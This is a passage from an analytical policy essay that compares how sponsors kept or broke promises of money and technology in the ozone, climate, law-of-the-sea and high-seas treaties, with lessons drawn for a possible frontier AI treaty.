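The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties promise cooperation without saying how much of it members will get, or what they may do if it never comes. Two environmental treaties went further. In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay developing countries' costs of giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have largely done so. In 1992 they made a similar promise about climate change, and developing countries have complained ever since that the money is late, too little or mostly lent. Much the same governments made both promises two years apart, so comparing them gives some idea of what makes a sponsor keep its word.

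### The 1987 offer: more time, and a penalty for outsiders

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancers and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, break down this ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

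Article 5 (Ozone Secretariat, *Special situation of developing countries*) let developing countries delay their cuts for ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. India and China had about 1.9 billion people between them, so they could have increased their use to some 570,000 tonnes a year at the limit, roughly half of what the whole world produced in 1986.

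The protocol also restricted trade with outsiders. From January 1990 members could not import the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Members were to extend the import ban to goods containing CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose its supply if it bought its CFCs abroad, and would lose customers if it exported refrigerators. These losses lower N, the value of the outside option in the joining rule.

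Few developing countries joined on these terms. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that by 1989 Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only developing countries with large CFC use to have joined. The protocol acknowledged that poor countries would need money and technology but did not specify who would provide them. The trade ban also put little pressure on countries that made their own CFCs, and if several of them stayed out, they could trade with one another.

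India and China were the producers that mattered most. China had twelve CFC factories in 1989 and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage, since they used 88% of the world's CFCs with less than a quarter of its people, and should pay the full extra cost of switching to substitutes. India also feared becoming dependent on substitutes it could not make. Both governments accepted that ozone loss was harmful. A Chinese official said that China, with a fifth of humanity, would suffer most from it, but would go on producing the chemicals because it had to modernise.

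Their absence could have ruined the treaty. One forecast had the two countries accounting for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. This gave them leverage that few non-frontier states have over AI today, because most could not credibly threaten to build dangerous AI themselves.

### The London deal of 1990

When members met in London in June 1990, 42 governments that had not joined also attended, including India's and China's. Delegates had to agree on the size of a fund, who would control it, how developing countries would get the substitutes, and what those countries could do if help did not arrive.

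The negotiators started with a paper by the Ozone Secretariat, which estimated that existing members would need about $120 million over three years and that a longer list of countries, including India, China and Brazil, would need another $100 million to $120 million. They settled on $160 million, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund*. The extra money was mainly for India and China. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, also promised at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to the Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Donors would therefore pay more only if the holdouts joined, and the holdouts could see the amount in advance.

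Each donor also owed a set amount. The Ozone Secretariat's *Appendices to Decision II/8 ("financial mechanism")* lists every contributor's share, based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget, with a ceiling of 25%. The United States owed $13.3 million of the $53.3 million due each year, while most developing members owed nothing.

Article 10 of the amended treaty, in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*, requires the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway, and an ozone-safe line costs $3 million, the Fund pays $1 million. Contributions to the Fund must come on top of existing aid.

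Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that runs the Fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. With all 14 voting, that means at least ten votes and at least four from each group. Neither donors seeking to impose conditions nor recipients seeking money can therefore pass a decision without votes from the other group.

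Delegates applied the same double majority to later changes in the phase-out timetable. Under the 1987 text, such changes had needed the support of countries that consumed at least half of the controlled chemicals, which in practice meant the rich ones. DeSombre points out that these adjustments bind every member, including those that vote against them. A developing country that joined was accepting cuts it could not foresee, but developing countries as a group could block them. A frontier AI treaty whose training limits had to fall over time could use the same voting rule.

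Technology was harder to settle. India wanted the treaty to compel Western companies to share their substitutes. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, recalled in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail", according to an opinion article in The Hindu. The demand failed after China softened its position. Under the new Article 10A, each member must take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reach developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This requires governments only to try, and private companies owned the patents, though Pfluger treats the article as a requirement to transfer the technology.

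India and its allies got a conditional obligation instead, a clause that makes developing states' compliance depend on money or technology arriving. Article 5(5) says that their ability to meet the controls "will depend upon" the financial cooperation in Article 10 and the technology transfer in Article 10A. Under the next two paragraphs, a developing country that has done all it can but still cannot comply because help was inadequate notifies the secretariat. Members must take up the case at their next meeting, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they do.

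The clause lets a government complain that help has fallen short without first being in breach. A complaint does not automatically release the country from its obligations, because members decide what happens next, again by double majority. The NPT has no similar clause, so a member that felt cheated over Article IV could only protest or withdraw.

At the end of the meeting, India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and China's delegate said the talks had made useful progress. Both promised only to recommend the treaty at home. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*.

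Pfluger concludes that payments and technology, together with the threat of trade penalties, mattered more than anything else to the Chinese and Indian governments. China had refrigerator exports to protect, and its environment agency could gain money and influence by running Fund projects. India exported little, and two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses that officials did not know how to find. India joined because it saw no better way to get help and avoid the penalties.

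The order of events supports this account. The treaty had included the ten-year delay and the trade ban since 1987, but neither country joined until members had created the Fund. The Fund therefore seems to have been necessary for these two, though the trade ban still applied, so we cannot know whether money alone would have been enough. South Korea, by contrast, joined in February 1992 without drawing on the Fund. It depended on exports and used a lot of CFCs per person, and it seems to have joined mainly because of the threat to its exports.

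Developing countries also did not have to trust the donors for long. Their first binding limit, a freeze on CFC consumption, took effect only in July 1999, so their governments had eight years to see whether the donors paid. By early 1999, donors had paid in more than $847 million, according to DeSombre. By contrast, the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to register their chips within 120 days.

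### Substitutes for sale, but not the means to make them

India's worry about technology was justified. The main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, and a few Western and Japanese companies held the patents and know-how for making it. They asked "prohibitive rates", according to Down To Earth's *The gas game*. Jayashree Watal, who had represented India in trade talks, later reported a quoted price of $25 million. Suppliers also proposed other terms, such as a majority stake in a joint venture or limits on Indian exports.

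*The gas game* adds that the Fund would not pay for patents and royalties, although the 1990 list of payable costs includes both. The committee may have read the list narrowly or thought the price unreasonable. In either case, India's right covered only "agreed" costs, and the committee had not agreed to this one. Many developing countries turned to HCFCs, which were cheaper. HCFCs damaged the ozone layer less than CFCs did, but still enough that members later had to phase them out too.

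The companies' position was defensible, because they had paid to develop the new chemicals and a government order to hand over the process would have discouraged further research. Indian factories could also buy HFC-134a without a licence to make it, and the Fund would help them convert their production lines. India still got its refrigerators but lost a share of the chemical business, at least until the Indian company SRF developed its own process.

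The argument over technology transfer went on for decades. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members set up a group in 1996 that included India, China and the United States to identify obstacles to transfer on "fair and most favourable conditions", a phrase from 1990. The argument continued when members negotiated limits on HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. *Resolving the IPR Issue during HFC Phase-down* (Bhushan, 2016) discusses the patents on the next refrigerant for car air conditioners.

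The ozone Fund was good at paying for poor countries to use a new technology. It did much less to help them produce it, which is what states such as India and Brazil want to do with AI.

### What the Fund paid for, and what it encouraged

By the usual measures, the ozone promise is one of the best-kept in the history of treaties. Every UN member has joined the treaty. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries for 10,584 projects. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012) reported that most members had met most of their targets well ahead of time.

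Individual countries often got less than they asked for. By mid-1995 India had received just over $10 million from a fund from which it expected about $2 billion, according to Sharma's *The phase continues* (1995). After four years of argument over the cost of closing India's CFC plants, the committee granted $82 million over ten years, about a third of the $250 million that India had requested, as Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reported. China did better in 2013, when the committee agreed to pay it up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). India had an obvious interest in a high estimate, so a grant of a third does not show that the committee cheated it, but it does show how much the word "agreed" in Article 10 mattered.

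Payment for restraint can also reward a country for building up first. Under the 1987 terms, the more a developing country consumed in the 1990s, the higher the level at which it would later have to freeze its consumption, and the Fund would pay to convert whatever plants the country had by then. DeSombre describes China asking for money in 1996 to convert one factory making halons, a fire-extinguishing gas that destroys ozone, while it was building others. This was legal, but the committee responded by making grants depend on a fall in a country's total consumption, and it refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995.

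An AI treaty that compensated states for programmes they gave up would create the same temptation, and chips are quicker to install than chemical plants are to build. The ozone committee's remedy, a cut-off date, should work for AI too, but only if sponsors announce it before states start to build.

Compliance with the ozone treaty has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one major CFC had been rising for several years, although production should have ended in 2010. Later measurements traced about half of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. Members also have not explained a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, and the amounts measured in the air. Scientists detected both problems by monitoring the atmosphere, without entering a factory. Hidden AI training releases no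 gas that could be monitored this way, so an AI treaty would need inspectors to detect violations.

The Fund now faces a more expensive task. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut the use of HFCs. Almost all have met their first targets, and HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated that the Fund will need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. Donors provided a record $965 million for the previous three years.

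Members met in Kigali in November 2026 to set the new amount, which EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported as $695 million. That would be a 28% cut and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. But the outlet may have swapped two digits of an unchanged $965 million budget, which would still be more than $250 million below the lowest estimate. Donors may be more willing to keep a promise when its cost is falling than when it is rising.

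### The climate convention's weaker version

The governments that negotiated the UN climate convention in 1992 borrowed heavily from the London deal. Article 4(3) commits rich countries to provide "new and additional" money for developing countries' agreed costs. Article 4(7) says that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on finance and technology. This wording is almost the same as Article 5(5) of the ozone treaty, but Article 4(7) adds that development and ending poverty come first.

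The surrounding terms are very different.

| | Ozone treaty after 1990 | Climate convention and later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| What the money covers | Agreed extra costs of meeting fixed targets | Agreed extra costs of broad measures; since 2009, a total to "mobilise" from many sources |
| Each donor's share | A percentage for each country | None |
| Who controls the money | One committee with equal votes | Mostly donor governments and development banks |
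| If help falls short | A procedure that holds off non-compliance proceedings | No procedure |
| Trade with outsiders | No trade in the controlled chemicals | No restriction |

Article 4(7) also released developing countries from very little, because the convention set no limits on their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for rich countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries. The United States, the largest donor, would not accept limits until developing countries did, and they would not do so until the money came. In the ozone talks in London, a fund that grew as countries joined had given each side a reason to compromise.

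Donors worried from the start that the ozone programme would set a precedent. At the 1990 meeting a major contributor, whom the official report does not name, said the programme should not serve as a model for other negotiations. DeSombre attributes early American opposition to the Fund to the same fear.

### The $100 billion and the argument about loans

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, rich countries set a goal of jointly mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The money could be public or private and come through governments, banks or other channels. In 2015 governments extended the goal to 2025.

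The usual count comes from the OECD, whose members include most of the donors. It found $83.3 billion for 2020, $89.6 billion for 2021 and $115.9 billion for 2022. By the donors' own figures, they reached the goal two years late.

Other counts are much lower. India's finance ministry accepted only $2.2 billion of the OECD's $62 billion estimate for 2014, the sum that dedicated climate funds had paid out. The charity Oxfam put the real value of the 2022 total at $28 billion to $35 billion. Most of the difference comes from loans, which the OECD counts at face value and which made up more than two-thirds of the public money in 2022.

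Suppose a country borrows $100 million for 20 years at 2% interest, when it would otherwise have to pay 6%. It pays $2 million a year and returns the $100 million at the end. At a 6% discount rate, those payments are worth about $54 million today, so the lender has in effect given away $46 million. The OECD total would count the full $100 million. It would also count $100 million for a loan at 6%, which contains no gift.

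Donors can fairly answer that they never promised grants. They pledged at Copenhagen to "mobilise" money, and a loan is a sensible way to pay for a solar farm that will earn money. It is a poor way to pay for a sea wall, which earns nothing, and several of the countries that need sea walls are already deep in debt. More basically, governments announced a number without agreeing what would count towards it. Donors could believe they had kept the promise while recipients believed the opposite, much as nuclear and non-nuclear states disagree about disarmament. A sponsor that promised "$10 billion of compute" under an AI treaty could start the same quarrel, since the phrase might mean donated chips, discounted cloud credits or loans to buy American hardware.

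### A larger goal, and pledges with conditions

Governments replaced the $100 billion goal at the Baku climate conference in November 2024. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The new goal is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead", alongside a call for everyone to work towards the larger figure. At 2.5% annual inflation, $300 billion in 2035 would be worth about $230 billion in 2024 money, roughly double what the OECD counted for 2022.

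India objected as soon as the conference president had declared the decision adopted. Its delegate, Chandni Raina, called the sum paltry and the document an "optical illusion", and said that the president had ignored India's request to speak before the decision. Nigeria and others supported her, but the goal stood. On the ozone Fund's committee, four of the seven developing-country members could have stopped such a decision.

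The United States, the largest donor, then stopped paying. Reporter.gr's *Οι χώρες συμφώνησαν σε αύξηση 10% του προϋπολογισμού του ΟΗΕ* reported that President Donald Trump had taken the country out of the 2015 Paris Agreement for a second time and ended its international climate finance. By its own account, the United States had provided about $11 billion in 2024. A private foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, promised to cover the American share of the climate secretariat's budget, but no foundation could replace the rest. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself. For a government estimating p, the chance that sponsors will deliver, the loss of American funding matters more than the dispute over loans, because one election was enough to cause it.

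Many developing countries have protected themselves by attaching conditions to their promises. Under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own climate plan, and many plans contain one target that the government will meet alone and a higher one that depends on support. Indonesia's 2022 plan promised to cut 2030 emissions to about 32% below the expected level, or to 43% below it with international help. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2024 that the world would warm by 2.8°C if countries met only their unconditional targets and by 2.6°C if they also met the conditional ones. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans, according to a draft of UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) that was under consideration at that month's climate conference in Türkiye.

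These conditions are hard to interpret. India promised that half of its power capacity would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and cheap foreign finance. It reached that share in 2025, five years early, although it was still complaining about the finance. Solar panels had become so cheap, mainly because of Chinese manufacturers, that the target made sense without much help. India may have overstated its need in order to bargain, or it may not have foreseen the fall in prices, and a sponsor reading a conditional pledge usually cannot tell which.

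Pledges of this kind would be less useful in a frontier AI treaty, because two-thirds of a promised emissions cut still does some good, while a country that inspected only two-thirds of its large data centres would leave the rest available for a hidden training run. The treaty could still copy the ozone procedure, which kept the obligation in place but gave a country that had received too little support time and a hearing.

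### Why donors kept one promise and not the other

The ozone bargain was very cheap relative to its benefits. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett uses official American estimates that put the long-run benefits of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had acted. The American share of the Fund, at most $60 million in the first three years, was so small by comparison that there was little reason to argue about it.

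Dealing with climate change costs far more than protecting the ozone layer, and donors have paid far more for it. The OECD's total for 2022 alone is over 25 times what the ozone Fund has granted since 1991, and even Oxfam's lower estimate for that year is at least six times as much. Rich countries broke the climate promise despite spending more on it, so ill will cannot be the main explanation. They had promised painfully large sums that their parliaments would have to keep approving. The proposed $3 billion AI fund is close to the ozone Fund in size, but the demand for compute it is meant to meet is closer in scale to the demand for climate finance.

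The number of products matters mainly because it affects cost. The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three halons. Pfluger points out that one group of chemicals replaced another, and that nobody cared what was in a refrigerator as long as it worked. Fossil fuels run power stations, cars, ships and steelworks, and replacing them changes how people live. AI, like fossil fuels, has many uses, and a state that gave up building it would have no harmless equivalent to switch to, unless the sponsors' models counted as one.

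Industry's interest in substitutes helped a great deal, but the treaty partly created that interest. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980, and DeSombre finds no sign that it was working on them in secret. It started again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they would sell only where governments forced customers to switch. Every country that joined the protocol became a market. Much of the Fund's money went to companies in donor countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise, so donor governments were partly paying their own firms. In climate, the companies that profit most from substitutes are Chinese makers of solar panels and batteries, and the 1992 convention does not oblige China to pay. American chip and cloud companies would gain from an AI fund as DuPont did from the ozone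 one. That makes such a fund more likely to survive, but it also gives recipients reason to look closely at what the fund buys.

Trade penalties worked for ozone because they were narrow. Members could stop trading a few chemicals with outsiders with almost no harm to themselves, so the threat was believable. A similar ban for climate would have to cover steel, cement and most manufactured goods, and it would hurt members as well as outsiders. The European Union now charges for the carbon in some imports, but the charge depends on how a product was made, not on whether the country it came from belongs to a treaty. AI chips look more like CFCs because they have few suppliers, so the plan to deny them to outsiders is easier to believe than a climate embargo. According to Pfluger, Barrett thinks penalties and payments work best together, and India's accession fits that view.

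Who controlled the money probably affected recipients' trust more than it affected whether the money arrived. The Green Climate Fund, set up in 2010, gives developing countries 12 of its 24 board seats. The United States pledged $3 billion to it in 2014 and had paid $2 billion by the time Trump cancelled the rest, so equal seats did not protect the fund from a donor's change of mind. The fund also handles only a few per cent of the climate finance that the OECD counts, whereas the ozone treaty's committee, which had equal votes, controlled nearly all of the promised money. An AI fund with a fair board would reassure few governments if the chips and models they wanted stayed with companies that the board could not instruct.

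## The law of the sea: when compulsory technology transfer kept the technology holders out

An international body can give orders to a private company if the company needs its permission to operate. Developing states relied on this in negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea between 1973 and 1982. The convention covers most uses of the oceans, but the hardest arguments were about mining. Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep Pacific floor, beyond any country's waters. A few Western and Japanese companies were developing machines to collect them, and hardly any developing country except India had a prospect of doing the same. Developing states won a clause that would have made these companies sell their technology, and the companies' home governments then stayed out of the treaty.

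### A mining company for all members

The convention made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind", meaning no state could claim it and everyone should benefit from its minerals. A new International Seabed Authority would issue mining contracts and have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would need sites, money and technology.

Annex III of the convention (United Nations, 1982) required an applicant to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose which part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states. An applicant had little reason to make one part worse, because it might end up with that part. Members would pay for the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees.

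Article 5 of the same annex required every mining company to promise in its contract to make its technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" whenever the Authority asked. This covered equipment, manuals, designs, training and the legal right to use them. The company could use a machine that belonged to someone else and was not on general sale only if the owner gave written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. A developing state that wanted to mine the reserved part could claim the same rights if the Enterprise had not already claimed them.

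The article would have forced companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, but it limited this duty in several ways. The Enterprise could invoke it only after finding that it could not buy equally good technology on the open market. Either side could take a dispute over price to arbitration, and a company whose offer was unfair would have 45 days to improve it. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. But the Enterprise itself would decide whether it could buy equally good technology on the open market, and commercial production could be decades away. A company would also be equipping a competitor that already had the company's survey data and cheap loans from governments.

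The clause in Annex III was much stronger than anything in the nuclear or ozone treaties, which left companies free to refuse to transfer technology. It made the transfer a duty under each company's contract. An AI treaty could do the same by allowing a company to carry out a large training run only if it agreed to license the resulting model to an international laboratory.

### The American refusal

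President Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the draft soon after taking office. In January 1982 he set six conditions for American support (Reagan Library, 1982). One was that the Senate should be likely to approve the treaty, which he believed ruled out "mandatory transfer of private technology". The conference adopted the convention that April with the transfer clause still in it, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions.

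Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign. In his second statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he objected that the seabed rules would discourage mining, give the United States too little say, and allow amendments to bind it without its approval. He also objected that they made technology transfer compulsory, did not assure future miners of access, and could let national liberation movements share the proceeds. Developing states had outvoted many of the governments that would have had to supply the money and equipment. Reagan pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of contributions to the UN.

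Other industrial states were less open about their objections. Britain and West Germany abstained and never signed. France, Japan, Canada and Australia voted in favour and signed. Belgium, Italy and the European Community signed in the last week before the deadline in December 1984, according to a United Nations status table (2024). None of these signatories ratified in the 1980s. Signing gave them a seat on the commission drafting the mining rules without obliging them to accept the rules it produced.

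The technology holders also had an alternative to joining the convention. The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, several allies did the same, and in 1984 eight industrial countries agreed not to license overlapping sites. The United States could also keep the parts of the convention it liked without joining. The White House's *President's Ocean Policy Statement* (1983) called the seabed provisions contrary to the interests of industrialised nations, but Reagan announced at the same time that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation.

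The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show that 63 states joined before governments changed the mining terms in July 1994. Iceland was the only Western industrial country among them, and the rest were developing states apart from Cyprus, Malta and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Article 5 applied only to companies that sought a contract from the Authority, and companies from countries outside the convention did not need one. As a result, almost no company was obliged to sell technology to the developing states.

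In the joining rule, p must therefore include the chance that the sponsors never join. Suppose a weak transfer clause is worth 40 to a developing state, and the chance that the technology holders will join and honour it is 90%, giving an expected value of 36. If a compulsory clause is worth 100 but the chance falls to 30%, its expected value is only 30. With these invented numbers, the stronger clause is worth demanding only if the chance stays above 36%.

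### The 1994 agreement

The UN Secretary-General began informal talks about the mining terms in 1990. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification, which meant the convention would take effect a year later without most of the countries that could pay for the Authority. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the convention's mining rules wherever the two conflict.

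| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mining companies must sell to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise and developing states buy on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Money for the Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members have no duty to finance any mine |
| Output | Limits that protect mines on land | No limits |
| Votes in the Authority's council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, unless most members of any one of four groups object |
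| Amendments to the mining rules | A review conference could bind states that disagreed | No such power |

Both texts use the phrase "fair and reasonable commercial terms", so the principle for setting the price hardly changed, but the 1994 agreement removed the compulsion to sell. If the Enterprise cannot find a seller, the Authority may ask mining companies and their governments to help the Enterprise obtain the technology, consistent with "effective protection of intellectual property rights". Governments must cooperate, but nobody can order a sale. Mexico got much the same result in 1967, when the nuclear treaty's sponsors replaced a duty to contribute with a duty to cooperate.

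Developing states kept the principle of common heritage and the reserved sites. They also kept a veto, because together they form one of the four voting groups. Two of the other groups represent the largest consumers of the minerals and the largest investors in seabed mining. Each of these two groups has four seats, so three governments in either one can block a decision. The agreement also reserves a seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, the United States.

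Australia and Germany joined the convention in October 1994, followed by Italy in 1995, France and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The convention had taken more than eleven years to gain its first 63 members on the UN's list, but it reached 100 less than two years after the new agreement. The United States signed the agreement the day after its adoption and applied it provisionally, but has never ratified either treaty.

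### Was the demand too high?

This sequence suggests that developing states had asked for too much. Washington had named compulsory transfer among its objections, and most industrial states joined after the new agreement removed it. Germany is the best evidence because a change of leader cannot explain its decision. Helmut Kohl was chancellor both when West Germany let the signing deadline pass in 1984 and when Germany joined eleven weeks after the terms changed. Germany also had another reason to join quickly, since the convention's new tribunal was to sit in Hamburg.

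Negotiators changed the financial terms, the voting rules, the output limits and the amendment rules at the same time as the technology clause, so the dates cannot show that the clause alone kept anyone out. The clause's direct cost to a mining company would probably have been modest, because the Enterprise would have paid for what it received. American officials also worried about precedent. One of Reagan's six conditions was that the treaty should set no undesirable precedents for other international organisations, and Bandow (1982), a former deputy American negotiator, warned in a letter that July that the treaty would influence other economic negotiations. Donors had the same fear about the ozone Fund eight years later. An AI company might refuse to license even an outdated model for fear of setting a precedent.

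Another explanation is that expectations of profit fell. Reagan conceded that demand did not yet justify seabed mining. Russia still expected mining to be at least ten to fifteen years away, according to a statement in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. The United States therefore lost little by refusing the convention in 1982, and developing states gave up little when they dropped the clause in 1994.

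Economic ideas had changed as well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* presents the original talks as a conflict between American free enterprise and developing states' plan to redistribute wealth and technology through a "New International Economic Order". By 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed and many developing countries were competing for foreign investment. The new agreement's preamble lists "market-oriented approaches" among the changes that made it necessary.

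The two explanations fit different decisions. The 1982 terms as a whole, including the technology clause, seem to be the main reason industrial states stayed out. The weak market and the change in ideas better explain why developing states agreed to softer terms. Neither helps much to explain why the United States still refuses to join.

*The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* argues that the new terms met all of Reagan's objections. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* replies that his objections went beyond mining, and cites his January 1982 statement and a private diary entry. The January statement is weak support, because Reagan introduced the six conditions as changes he wanted "in the deep seabed mining area", and his chief negotiator, Malone (1982), described them to Congress the same way. The diary entry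 is better evidence of what Reagan thought, but later presidents of both parties asked the Senate to approve the convention. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and the full Senate has never voted on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* notes that the foreign relations committee held three hearings in the 2011–2012 Congress and then took no action. Once a sponsor has rejected a treaty, a minority of its legislators may be able to keep the country out even after negotiators remove the offending clause.

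The Enterprise has never mined anything, and the option of staying outside the convention still causes problems. In January 2026 the American ocean agency simplified applications under the 1980 mining law. The American subsidiary of a Canadian company then applied to explore and mine about 65,000 square kilometres of international seabed, according to *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The convention forbids members to recognise such claims but, unlike the ozone treaty, does not ban trade with non-members.

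A similar demand would be riskier in an AI treaty. Nobody was earning money from the seabed in 1982, whereas models are the main asset of frontier AI companies, so their home governments would resist a forced licence more strongly. Developing states would also find it harder to drop a claim to something so valuable. The seabed convention could take effect without the United States, but an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out many of the companies it was meant to restrain. Sponsors that feared frontier AI, however, would want the treaty for their own safety, and might concede more to get it than Washington would concede for a seabed company it had never wanted.

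### The high seas treaty of 2023

Governments returned to shared ocean resources in June 2023, when they adopted a treaty on biodiversity in waters beyond national control. The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026 and covers marine protected areas, environmental assessments, technology and marine genetic resources, which are materials from sea life whose genes may be useful for medicines and other products.

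This time developing states did not get compulsory transfer. Members must ensure capacity building "within their capabilities", but they need only cooperate to achieve the transfer of marine technology. Under Article 43, transfer should take place on "fair and most favourable terms", which is close to the ozone treaty's wording. The terms should also be "mutually agreed", which lets owners refuse, as the UN's 2024 resolution on AI does. Negotiators of the 2025 pandemic agreement also chose voluntary wording.

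The terms on money are firmer. SPREP's *Use of Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) explains that members must share the benefits of marine genetic resources, including data and financial gains. This also applies to benefits from digital records of the DNA, so a company cannot avoid sharing by working from a database instead of a sample. It would be hard to calculate how much of each product's value comes from these resources, and profits may take decades to appear. Article 14 therefore starts with a payment that does not depend on profits. On top of its share of the treaty's budget, each developed member pays half that amount into a special fund every year. If developed members owed $8 million of a $10 million budget, for example, the fund would receive $4 million a year.

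That is reliable but small. Members can later replace it with a percentage of sales, payments when a product reaches certain stages, or a fee based on each country's overall activity. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can approve the change, though any member may put off applying it for up to four years. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) counted 22 African states among 104 members in October, too few to block such a decision alone.

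States have joined the High Seas Treaty much faster than they joined the 1982 convention. It reached 60 ratifications in two years, and High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reported the hundredth in September 2026, after Germany, Canada, Australia, Papua New Guinea, Zimbabwe and Brunei ratified in the same week. China, Japan and France are also members, as is Türkiye, which voted against the 1982 convention and remains outside it. Only members can vote at the first conference in January 2027, which gives states a reason to join quickly. Nigeria ratified in November, but South Africa still had not by late that month, according to allAfrica's *SA Risks Being Benched As World Decides Who Controls the High Seas* (2026).

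The softer clause probably made it easier for rich countries to join, but they also had less to lose, because the treaty does not set up a rival to their companies and marine genes have so far produced little revenue to share. Some recipients doubt that they will gain much. In allAfrica's *The BBNJ Agreement*, a former president of Seychelles writes that developing countries are often invited to global talks only to find the real advantages out of reach in distant laboratories, research ships and data systems. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, even though this treaty does not make technology transfer compulsory.

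## The pandemic agreement: pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

Developing states have more leverage in public health than they had in the seabed talks, where they demanded technology from companies that needed nothing from them. Vaccine makers need a sample of the pathogen (the virus or other microbe that causes a disease) or its genetic sequence, and many dangerous outbreaks begin in developing countries, which can withhold both. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, but no government can sign it until the members agree on what countries will get for sharing samples and sequences.

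### Indonesia stops sending samples

Countries had sent flu samples free to a WHO network of laboratories since 1952, and the laboratories passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers. By early 2007 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a trial vaccine from an Indonesian virus without asking her government. Indonesia probably could not have afforded enough doses. It stopped sending samples and demanded a share of the vaccines that companies made from them.

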